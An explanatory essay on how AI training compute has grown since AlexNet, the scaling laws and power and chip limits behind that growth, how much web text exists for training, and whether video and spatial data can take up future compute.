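# Training compute since AlexNet, and whether video and spatial data can take up more of it as text runs short

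## The claim that visual data can take up growing compute

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. It has grown enormously since 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs, began the current era of AI research. The largest recent models have learned mainly from text that people wrote, and people write new text far more slowly than companies add computing power. Some researchers therefore look to images, video, three-dimensional scenes and data from robots as the next large supply of training data.

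Justin Johnson, a computer-vision researcher, gave a short version of the idea in Latent Space's *After LLMs*, a podcast episode of 25 November 2025. He said a graphics card now delivers about a thousand times the performance of one from AlexNet's day, and developers train one model on thousands or tens of thousands of cards at once. By his estimate, a single model can now use "about a million fold more" compute than when he started his doctorate in 2012, though this rough figure is too low for the very largest runs. Visual and spatial data need much more processing than language does, and Johnson thought them "a good way to soak up" the compute still becoming available. Latent Space's episode page goes further, calling such data the "most compelling" use of modern clusters "compared to language alone", a ranking Johnson did not make himself.

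Fei-Fei Li also argues for training on visual data in *From Words to Worlds*, an essay of the same month, but her reason is that language models lack spatial abilities. Li led the building of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which AlexNet was trained. She calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and writes that even the models of late 2025 that took in pictures rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation or size. She proposes world models, which predict or generate how a scene looks and changes, often in response to actions. She thinks the internet already holds plenty of images and video to train them, but that the field still lacks a model design that can extract spatial information from flat frames "at comparable scale" to language. She regards spatial intelligence as a complement to language.

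The two arguments can come apart. Johnson starts from a surplus of compute and looks for something to feed it, while Li starts from things that machines do badly. If a modest amount of visual training were enough to teach a model about distance and rotation, Li would be right and most of Johnson's new compute would still need another use. Both had a commercial interest in the idea. With Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall they had founded World Labs in early 2024, and the company had just released Marble, a system that turns text or pictures into 3D scenes that a user can edit. (The company has since agreed to join the chipmaker AMD, as World Labs (2026) announced in September.)

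### What training is and what it costs

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets. For a language model, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training program checks which token really came next, works out which small change to each parameter would have made that token more likely, shifts all the parameters a little that way, and repeats the process on more text. The usual score is the loss, the average of ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the true token. The loss on a token is 1.39 when *p* is 1/4 and zero when *p* is 1.

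Pictures fit the same scheme once software has cut them into patches and treated each patch as a token. Video produces tokens much faster than speech. One of the podcast's hosts estimated that a person talking for 24 hours at 150 words a minute would produce about 215,000 tokens. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, a study from Meta, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 64.4 billion tokens from 6.99 million YouTube clips of 16 frames each, or about 576 tokens a frame. They kept only one frame every five seconds, but at that rate an hour of video still comes to about 415,000 tokens, nearly twice as many as the 24 hours of speech.

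The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a simple estimate of the total that has become standard:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens seen in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. Learning from the error takes four more: two to calculate how the loss depends on a layer's parameters, and two to calculate how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to correct earlier layers.

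Training a model with one billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × 20.2 × 10^9, or about 1.2 × 10^20, FLOP under the rule. A machine that sustained 10^15 FLOP per second would finish in about 34 hours. Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in PF-days. One PF-day is the work such a machine does in a day (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP), so this example takes about 1.4 PF-days.

The rule has two exceptions that matter for visual models. In a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only a small part of the network, N should include only the parameters that a token uses. The rule also leaves out attention, the step where the network compares each token with the others in view. The online textbook chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, gives the extra compute as T/8W of the rest for a network of typical proportions, where T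 is the number of tokens in view and W is the width of the network (how many numbers represent each token). This is negligible for short passages of text in a large model, but substantial for long stretches of video. A 16-frame clip in the Meta study holds about 9,200 tokens, and the model's width is 2,048, so attention adds slightly more than half to the 6ND figure.

### Scaling laws and the compute ceiling of a dataset

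A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power of each quantity when the other two were not limiting. For compute the exponent was about 0.05, so the loss fell slowly but steadily. Ten times the compute cut it by about 11%, and a millionfold increase, Johnson's figure, would halve it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, cautions that such a law is a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental regimes.

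The steady return depends on parameters and data growing together. When Kaplan and colleagues held either one fixed, they saw diminishing returns, and this is the root of the worry about text. How much data a bigger budget needs is a question to which the field changed its answer in 2022. Kaplan's group had put most new compute into larger models, with data growing only as C^0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens and fitted the loss with

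L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen too little data. For a fixed budget C, raising N means lowering D, and researchers call the split with the lowest loss compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues found by three methods that N and D should grow at nearly the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. In practice that means about 20 tokens per parameter.

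The Chinchilla researchers traced much of the disagreement to the earlier group's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the model's adjustments over a run) for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was. They tested their answer by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the older Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 study differed from a standard formula by up to 15.2%. They refitted everything with alternative counts and still got a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

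This revision explains much of the current interest in new kinds of data. A millionfold increase in compute calls for about 1,000 times as many tokens on Hoffmann's exponent, compared with only about 40 times as many on Kaplan's.

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the compute ceiling of a dataset: the compute of the largest compute-optimal training run that the dataset can supply without repeating data. With 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, and C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 0.3D². Hoffmann and colleagues projected these combinations:

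| Tokens in the dataset | Parameters of the matching model | Compute ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20.2 billion | 1 billion | 1.21 × 10^20 |
| 205.1 billion | 10 billion | 1.23 × 10^22 |
| 1.5 trillion | 67 billion | 5.76 × 10^23 |
| 21.2 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10^26 |
| 216.2 trillion | 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10^28 |

The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the models trained in the study. The ceiling grows with the square of the dataset's size, so doubling the dataset quadruples the ceiling.

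A developer can use more compute than the ceiling by training on the same data again or by building a larger model than the data justify, but the ordinary scaling laws no longer describe the return beyond that point. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) notes that those laws assume a single pass over fresh data, and distinguishes runs limited by compute from runs limited by data or model size. Many developers also deliberately stop well short of the ceiling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio, training on a given dataset uses only about a hundredth of the compute that its ceiling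 allows.

The formula is also harder to apply to visual data. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off between model size and data outside language, but they measured the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter on text and code. The number of visual tokens also depends on how finely each frame is divided. Cutting each frame into four times as many patches gives the same footage four times as many tokens and, by the formula, a compute ceiling sixteen times as high.

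### Three senses of "absorb"

So it matters what people mean when they say that data can absorb compute, or soak it up. At least three things are in play:

- **Spending.** There is enough data to keep the machines busy.
- **Learning.** The model's error keeps falling as the compute goes in.
- **Value.** The abilities that result are worth the compute, compared with what else it could have bought.

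Data can take up any amount of compute without further lowering a model's loss or adding to its abilities. Suppose a program generates endless video in which every pixel takes one of 256 shades of grey at random. A developer can spend any amount of compute on it, and the formula for the ceiling would give it a higher ceiling than all the text in the world. But the best possible prediction gives each shade a 1 in 256 chance, for a loss of 5.55 per pixel, and a tiny network reaches that almost at once. All of that loss is irreducible, so a model a trillion times larger does no better, and training it adds no ability.

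*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction exact. Its definition covers all programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset within some limit on computing time. The best program is the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the expected length of the data when compressed using its predictions. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that a learner with that much compute can extract. The expected length of the compressed data measures what looks random to that learner. For *n* random bits, the compressed data still take *n* bits, and a trivial program already brings the total to *n* plus a small constant. The best program therefore cannot be longer than that constant, however much noise there is. In the paper's visual example, photographs of animals with their pixels uniformly shuffled contain a great deal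 of information but teach a network no complex features.

A network can learn a lot from real video, unlike noise, but what it learns may not be useful. A model trained on years of footage of a single river might keep improving its forecast of the ripples for a very long time, and few people would want the result. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model takes in, whether or not that structure helps with any particular task.

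The value of visual training also depends on which company is paying for it. World Labs' product is a convincing 3D scene, so better scenes directly improve what it sells. A company that sells a general assistant would ask whether visual training makes the assistant better at its work or opens a market such as robotics, and whether the same FLOP would have done more elsewhere. For such a company, the podcast page's "most compelling" needs much more evidence than Johnson's "good way".

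### The argument in six premises

Spelt out in full, the claim that visual data can take up the new compute rests on six premises.

1. **Compute keeps growing.** Developers will go on having much more of it for a single model than they have now.
2. **Text cannot absorb it.** The compute ceiling of the available human-written text lies below what developers will be able to spend.
3. **Other ways of spending compute on language do not suffice.** These include repeated passes over the same text, text that models write themselves, and training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.
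4. **Visual data are plentiful.** Enough distinct images, video and 3D recordings exist, in a form that developers can get at and use.
5. **Visual models keep improving with compute.** Their error goes on falling at large scale.
6. **The gains are useful.** The abilities that come out are ones that people want, at a cost that compares well with the alternatives.

Nearly the same argument now appears in the research literature. Hwang and colleagues open their paper by noting that training sets grow faster than people write, that repeated text helps less and less after a few passes, and that models trained repeatedly on synthetic text get worse. They conclude that continued scaling "necessitates drawing upon non-text modalities", and name video as the largest source. They leave out trial-and-error training, which is a large omission because a developer who can use the new compute productively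 on such training has much less reason to turn to video.

The premises about growing compute, text and its substitutes establish that developers will have more compute than they can use well on language. The other three premises match the three senses of "absorb". Visual data must be plentiful enough to spend the compute on, models must learn from them so that error falls, and the gains must be useful enough to have value. If developers found good ways to spend all their compute on language, visual data could still be worth having, but developers wouldn't have to turn to them. If visual models stopped improving at some moderate scale, developers would train them up to that scale and put the rest of the budget elsewhere. Li's case is less vulnerable because it needs only the visual data, models that learn from them, and a use for the result. It would hold even if text were unlimited.

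## How training compute grew from AlexNet to today's clusters

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. The network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one card, so they put half of it on each. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, going through the full set 90 times in between five and six days. The network's size was limited by the cards' memory and by how long the researchers were willing to train it, and they thought that faster cards and more pictures would be enough to improve it.

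OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, works out the compute of that run in two ways. One multiplies the number of cards by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip really delivers in training:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The run length is 5.5 days. The 33% is OpenAI's guess from its own experience, since chips spend much of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. The other way avoids that guess by counting operations. To classify one photograph, AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition. Counting the additions doubles the figure, and learning from the error triples it again:

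1.2 million photographs × 90 passes × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.006 PF-days. If each photograph counted as one token, the 6ND rule for language models would give a figure about twelve times too low for AlexNet's roughly 60 million parameters. This is because many of the network's layers slide the same small filters across the whole picture, so they use each parameter many times.

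### The record since 2012

Over the next few years, researchers mostly learned to use more chips together. Until 2014, by OpenAI's account, most notable results came from one to eight chips. Large runs then grew to between 10 and 100 chips and stayed in that range for a while. Researchers usually gave each chip a copy of the model and a different batch of examples, then averaged the chips' corrections after each step. Past a certain number of chips, the extra examples in each step added little. From 2016, very large batches, better links between chips and new training methods raised that limit.

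The most visible result was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Self-play also produced its training data, so DeepMind didn't have to find more data to match the extra compute.

The table tracks the record for training compute from AlexNet onwards. The figures up to 2017 come from OpenAI's analysis, and GPT-3's comes from applying the 6ND rule to its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The later figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models. In June 2026, *Power & grid demand*, a web page about data centres, reproduced Epoch's list of the largest training runs.

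| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 1 |
| VGG (image recognition) | 2014 | 8.5 × 10^18 | 17 |
| Google's neural translation system | 2016 | 7 × 10^21 | 14,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 300,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 600,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 100 million |
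| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3 × 10^26 | 600 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 billion |

The growth rate depends a good deal on the starting point. OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012, or grew roughly tenfold a year, compared with doubling about every two years from 1959 to 2012. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other models of its time, so from there to Grok 4 the record rose only about 2.9 times a year, compared with about 4.2 times a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Since AlexNet, the record has grown almost exactly fivefold a year on average. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1 times a year since 2010 for the most notable models of each period. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of 5 November 2026, gives 5 times a year since 2020 for the largest language models, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

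xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If the record had kept rising fivefold a year, some model would by now have been trained with about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI had also projected from past trends that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but the June 2026 list has three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4.

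Secrecy explains some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says there is little data on the leading companies' closed models after early 2025, so a larger run may well have gone unreported. alby13 (2026), a blogger, relayed a statement by Musk in April that his company's Colossus 2 data centre was training seven models at once. The largest had 10 trillion parameters and needed about two months for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage. Colossus 2 then had the capacity of roughly 560,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that trained Grok 4. Half of that capacity, running for two months at 40% utilisation, would supply about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. On those assumptions, the model would already have passed Grok 4 in training compute, but Musk did not say how much of the site it used.

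Companies also changed how they used their compute. The June list puts GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a sixth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting much of their compute into experiments to test training recipes before committing to a long run. It adds that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, possibly because xAI lacked some of its rivals' improvements in method. If that account is right, the pause in record-size training runs was partly the companies' choice. The account also complicates Johnson's picture of compute waiting for a use, because the companies were already using theirs for experiments.

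### How researchers estimate a secret run

Few developers now publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the institute estimates it. Where it knows a model's design and the amount of training data, it counts operations. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by training time, peak speed per chip and utilisation, which it takes to be typically 30–50% for large runs. When even the hardware is unknown, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it does know.

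These methods agree closely when there is good public information. For the original Transformer, the 2017 network on which today's language models build, OpenAI and Epoch separately estimated 7.7 and 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, a difference of about 10%. Estimates can be very loose when that information is missing. Epoch grades its estimates as confident, likely or speculative, meaning that the true figure has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it depends on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, a factor of 31 puts GPT-4's training compute anywhere from twice GPT-3's to slightly more than Grok 4's.

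Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on an estimated 246 million H100-hours. It derived the hours from what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3 and from assumptions about how far the company had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's statements are often vague. An H100 peaks at about 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 246 million hours at full speed would give 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. For the total to be 5 × 10^26, utilisation must have been about 57%, which is above Epoch's typical range.

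In a Latent Space interview, the investor Anjney Midha puts the best current utilisation at 60–70%, compared with about 32% for Gopher in 2021 and 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022. But according to the same page, xAI may have put buying chips ahead of using them well. At 40% utilisation, Grok 4's training compute would be 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly below the estimate for GPT-4.5. The order of the top three is therefore uncertain, but only a much larger error would change the general picture of training compute several hundred million to a billion times AlexNet's.

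Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's data, defines training compute as pretraining plus later fine-tuning. The record for total training compute can therefore rise even if the compute used on human-written text stays the same.

### Where the billionfold increase came from

The same formula gives the training compute for both AlexNet and Grok 4, so the growth between them can be split into four factors. Epoch's chip-hour figure doesn't show how many chips ran at once, so the table uses an assumed count of 200,000, the size of xAI's first Colossus data centre from February 2025. At that count, the run lasts 51 days.

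| | AlexNet | Grok 4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip (FLOP per second) | 1.58 × 10^12 | 989 × 10^12 | 626 times |
| Number of chips | 2 | 200,000 | 100,000 times |
| Length of run | 5.5 days | 51 days | 9.3 times |
| Utilisation | 33% | 57% | 1.7 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 billion times |

The product would be the same if xAI instead used 100,000 chips for 102 days. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for more than half of the growth and the speed of each chip for just under a third. Because most of the growth came from buying more chips, the trend can end for reasons unrelated to engineering.

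Johnson reached his estimate of a millionfold increase on Latent Space by multiplying only two of these factors, the gain per card and the number of cards. The upper end of his range, 20,000 cards, would be 10,000 times AlexNet's two. Multiplied by his thousandfold gain per card, that makes a ten-millionfold increase before counting the longer run. The largest known runs use ten times as many chips as that.

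His figure is still about right for many serious models. A million times AlexNet's training compute is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Epoch estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, based on a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour. At the same cost per operation, training AlexNet would cost 49 cents, and a model with a million times its compute would cost $490,000, which many start-ups could pay.

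The 626-fold gain per chip compares two different kinds of arithmetic. The GTX 580's speed is for 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant decimal digits, while the H100's is for 16-bit numbers, which carry two or three, in circuits that only multiply tables of numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 reaches about 67 × 10^12 FLOP per second, 42 times the GTX 580's speed. The other factor of 15 comes from the special circuits and the shorter numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 is twice as fast as with 16-bit numbers, at 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP per second. That is about 1,250 times the GTX 580's speed, close to Johnson's figure of a thousand.

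Neural networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic well, so most of this gain is real for training. Epoch's database counts every operation as one FLOP, whatever its precision. The length of the numbers can't be halved indefinitely, because a number needs at least one bit and training gets harder to keep stable well before that.

### Capacity and the share that one run gets

Epoch AI measures data centres in H100-equivalents, a unit that its *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines by 8-bit speed. A run in 16-bit arithmetic therefore gets only half the operations that the figure suggests. By this measure, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

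Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3-fold a year. It had only ten data points, and when it added plausible errors to them, annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. It also cautions that the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training cluster, since an owner may divide a site among several jobs or customers. Colossus 2's listed users, for example, are SpaceX's AI division, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic, and SpaceX was training seven models on its part of the site in the spring.

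Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, then the largest data center, could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or nearly one the size of Grok 4's. The comparison is fair because Lee used the site's 16-bit speed, but nobody has suggested that Microsoft and OpenAI used the site that way.

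Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates, from OpenAI's disclosures of its power capacity, that the company had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the 2025 fleet could have repeated the training of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest known run, about once a week. Most of such a fleet answers users' requests or runs experiments. A developer could therefore do a much larger training run without buying more chips by taking capacity from that other work, but it would lose some revenue or research.

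To return to the fivefold trend today, a developer would need a training run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would take all of Colossus 2 about three months at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. Because three companies share the site, such a run there seems unlikely in 2026.

### How long growth can continue

Epoch AI finds that the cost of training the largest models has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that the computing speed a dollar buys has risen by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Together, these produce the 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute. Higher spending contributes more than better chips, and if spending on the largest run stopped rising, compute would grow by only about half each year. If spending kept to its trend from Grok 4's $490 million, a single run would cost about $21 billion in mid-2028 and more than $250 billion in mid-2030.

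**Run length.** Training for longer gets more compute out of the same chips. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models grew by a factor of 1.4 a year from 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in compute after 2018. Run length has an economic limit, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods.

Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training *L* years before it. The run gets *L* years of computing, but its chips and methods are *L* years old by the end. If progress multiplies the value of a chip-hour by e^g each year, the total value of the run's computing is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch used yearly improvement factors of 3 for methods and 1.35 for hardware performance per dollar, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40 and L ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.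 Given the uncertainty in those rates, L could be from 6 to 14 months. The more recent hardware figure of 1.49 would shorten the 8.6-month estimate to about 8 months.

Epoch expected the trend in run length to reach the limit around May 2027, but the largest runs seem further from it than the trend implies. Grok 4 took about 51 days if it used 200,000 chips, and Musk spoke of two months for pretraining the 10-trillion-parameter model. Extending such a run to the limit would give four or five times the compute, but a company can do that only once. After that, a growth rate of 5 would drop to about 3.6 unless companies added chips faster than before.

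The electrical power needed to train one leading model has more than doubled every year (You and Owen, 2025). Grok 4's training run used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, an average of about 250 megawatts over 51 days. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest single site doubles every ten months and its computing capacity every seven, which implies that performance per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year. OpenAI's disclosures imply a slightly lower rate of about 1.3-fold a year, since its power capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts and its computing capacity rose about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025.

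So if runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would require the power for a single run to grow about 3.6-fold a year, from 250 megawatts in mid-2025 to about 11 gigawatts in mid-2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents across all the leading AI chips sold up to that point, and those chips alone would have drawn a little over 10 gigawatts. It seems unlikely that a single run will reach that scale within three years of Grok 4.

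A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that could host a record run before the end of 2028 are already visible in satellite images or permits. Epoch surveyed the largest sites using this evidence and expected none meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The next sites are a Google DeepMind site of about 2 million H100-equivalents, another in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, of about 3.5 million, and Hyperion. The increase from Colossus 2 in November 2026 to Hyperion in January 2028 is slightly more than a doubling each year.

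These plans allow a rough test of the fivefold trend. Suppose Meta gave all of Hyperion to one model for nine months from January 2028, at 40% utilisation. The run would come to 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 7 × 10^28 if every operation used 8 bits. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 calls for about 9 × 10^28 by that October. Even a company that turned over the largest planned site to a single run would fall short, then, though not by much in the 8-bit case. (Epoch's dates are uncertain too, and it thinks delays likelier than early completion.)

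A developer could get past the limits of one site by linking chips across several. Epoch says that engineers have shown this to work below the scale of the largest runs, but that it is still uncommon. The difficulty, which also held back large runs in 2014, is that all the chips have to combine their corrections before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full set of 16-bit corrections takes up two terabytes. If the links are slow, the chips wait and utilisation falls. Adding chips then yields less training, and the 1.7-fold gain from utilisation since AlexNet could start to reverse. Chips can instead exchange corrections less often, but the model may not learn as well.

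**Chip supply.** The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at about sixfold and sees signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in chips it makes for Google, twice as much as in the previous quarter and more than the capacity of Colossus 2.

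The world has enough AI chips for one enormous training run, if someone is willing to gather them. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. Both companies' compute has been growing faster than the industry's. If two companies with a fifth of the total quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

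Epoch finds that once that headroom is gone, fourfold growth would require investment in AI hardware and data centres to more than double every year. That investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In 2018, OpenAI said absolute limits were far away because the world's entire budget for computer hardware was $1 trillion a year. Epoch says on its summary page that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030", but concludes in this more detailed analysis that such growth cannot last unless AI itself greatly speeds up the economy. The detailed analysis is more convincing because it accounts for investment and chip supply, while the summary extrapolates from past growth.

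Slower growth would still be growth, and the first premise of the argument for visual data asks for no particular speed. The speed does decide how soon the need for more data becomes pressing:

| What happens | Growth in compute per year | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2020 continues | 5 times | 4.3 years |
| The largest runs grow with chip sales | 2.5 times | 7.5 years |
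| Spending stays flat and only chips improve | 1.49 times | 17 years |

The middle row looks the most plausible for the years around 2030, once the biggest developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. It too depends on investment growing by roughly 70% a year, as it recently has at the largest cloud companies.

Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a compute-optimal training run with as much compute as Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens. A run with a thousand times as much compute would need about 1,300 trillion.

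## How much training text exists and when it runs short

Developers can find 41 trillion tokens of text, since the web holds several hundred trillion. Whether 1,300 trillion exist depends on what one counts. The widest count covers everything people have put online, including posts on closed platforms such as Facebook. The indexed web is the part that search engines list, and a company's own crawlers can easily find and copy it. Much of it is advertisements, menus and copies of other pages. Developers remove the duplicates, filter the rest for quality, and train on what remains.

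### How Epoch AI counted the text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it thoroughly in 2024. The revision starts by estimating the number of pages in Google's index. They picked 100 words, some common and some rare, and measured how often each appeared in a large sample of web pages. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index must hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% range from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

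For the amount of text on a page, they turned to Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training sets derive. Its average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 × 10^9 pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their published median is 510 trillion tokens, because they combined the full range of each figure in a simulation instead of multiplying the best guesses. They also used platforms' user statistics to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled that figure to the number of internet users in every other year, added up the years, and got 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, which is an upper bound for the indexed part.

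They then adjusted for quality, judging that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the deduplicated web without losing much performance. The low end matches an experiment by Marion and colleagues, who cut part of Common Crawl to a fifth of its size with ordinary filters. They got the best model by training on only the better half of what was left, or about 10% of the original text.

In the last step, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the filtered stock by up to five, because a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, calls the result the "effective" stock and puts it at about 300 trillion tokens.

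| Stock of text | Tokens (trillions) | Range (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Effective stock, after filtering and counting repeated passes | 300 | 100–1,000 |

The amount of distinct, usable text is therefore well below 300 trillion tokens. According to Epoch's summary, repetition raised the estimate by a factor of two to five, which implies 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. Keeping 10–40% of the indexed web gives 51 to 204 trillion. A round estimate of 100 trillion falls within both ranges, though the true number could easily be half or double that.

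Villalobos and colleagues estimated when models would use the full stock of text by averaging two projections of demand. For the first, they extended the past growth of training sets, 2.4-fold a year, from a base of about 10 trillion tokens. For the second, they converted a forecast of training compute into tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. They assumed the stock would grow by between zero and 10% a year. Demand will most likely reach the stock in 2028, with an 80% chance of a date between 2026 and 2032. By then they expect an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

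### What changed after 2022

The first version of the forecast was much more pessimistic. *Will we run out of ML data?*, the researchers' 2022 summary, projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Its high-quality category was a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, totaling about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections. That finding raised the estimate fivefold, and allowing for repeated passes over the text raised it by a further factor of two to five.

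Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, so developers passed the old limit of 10 trillion about when the 2022 paper said they would, and their models kept improving. The paper's forecast of demand was accurate, but it was wrong about what counted as good text. The estimate of 300 trillion could be wrong for the same reason.

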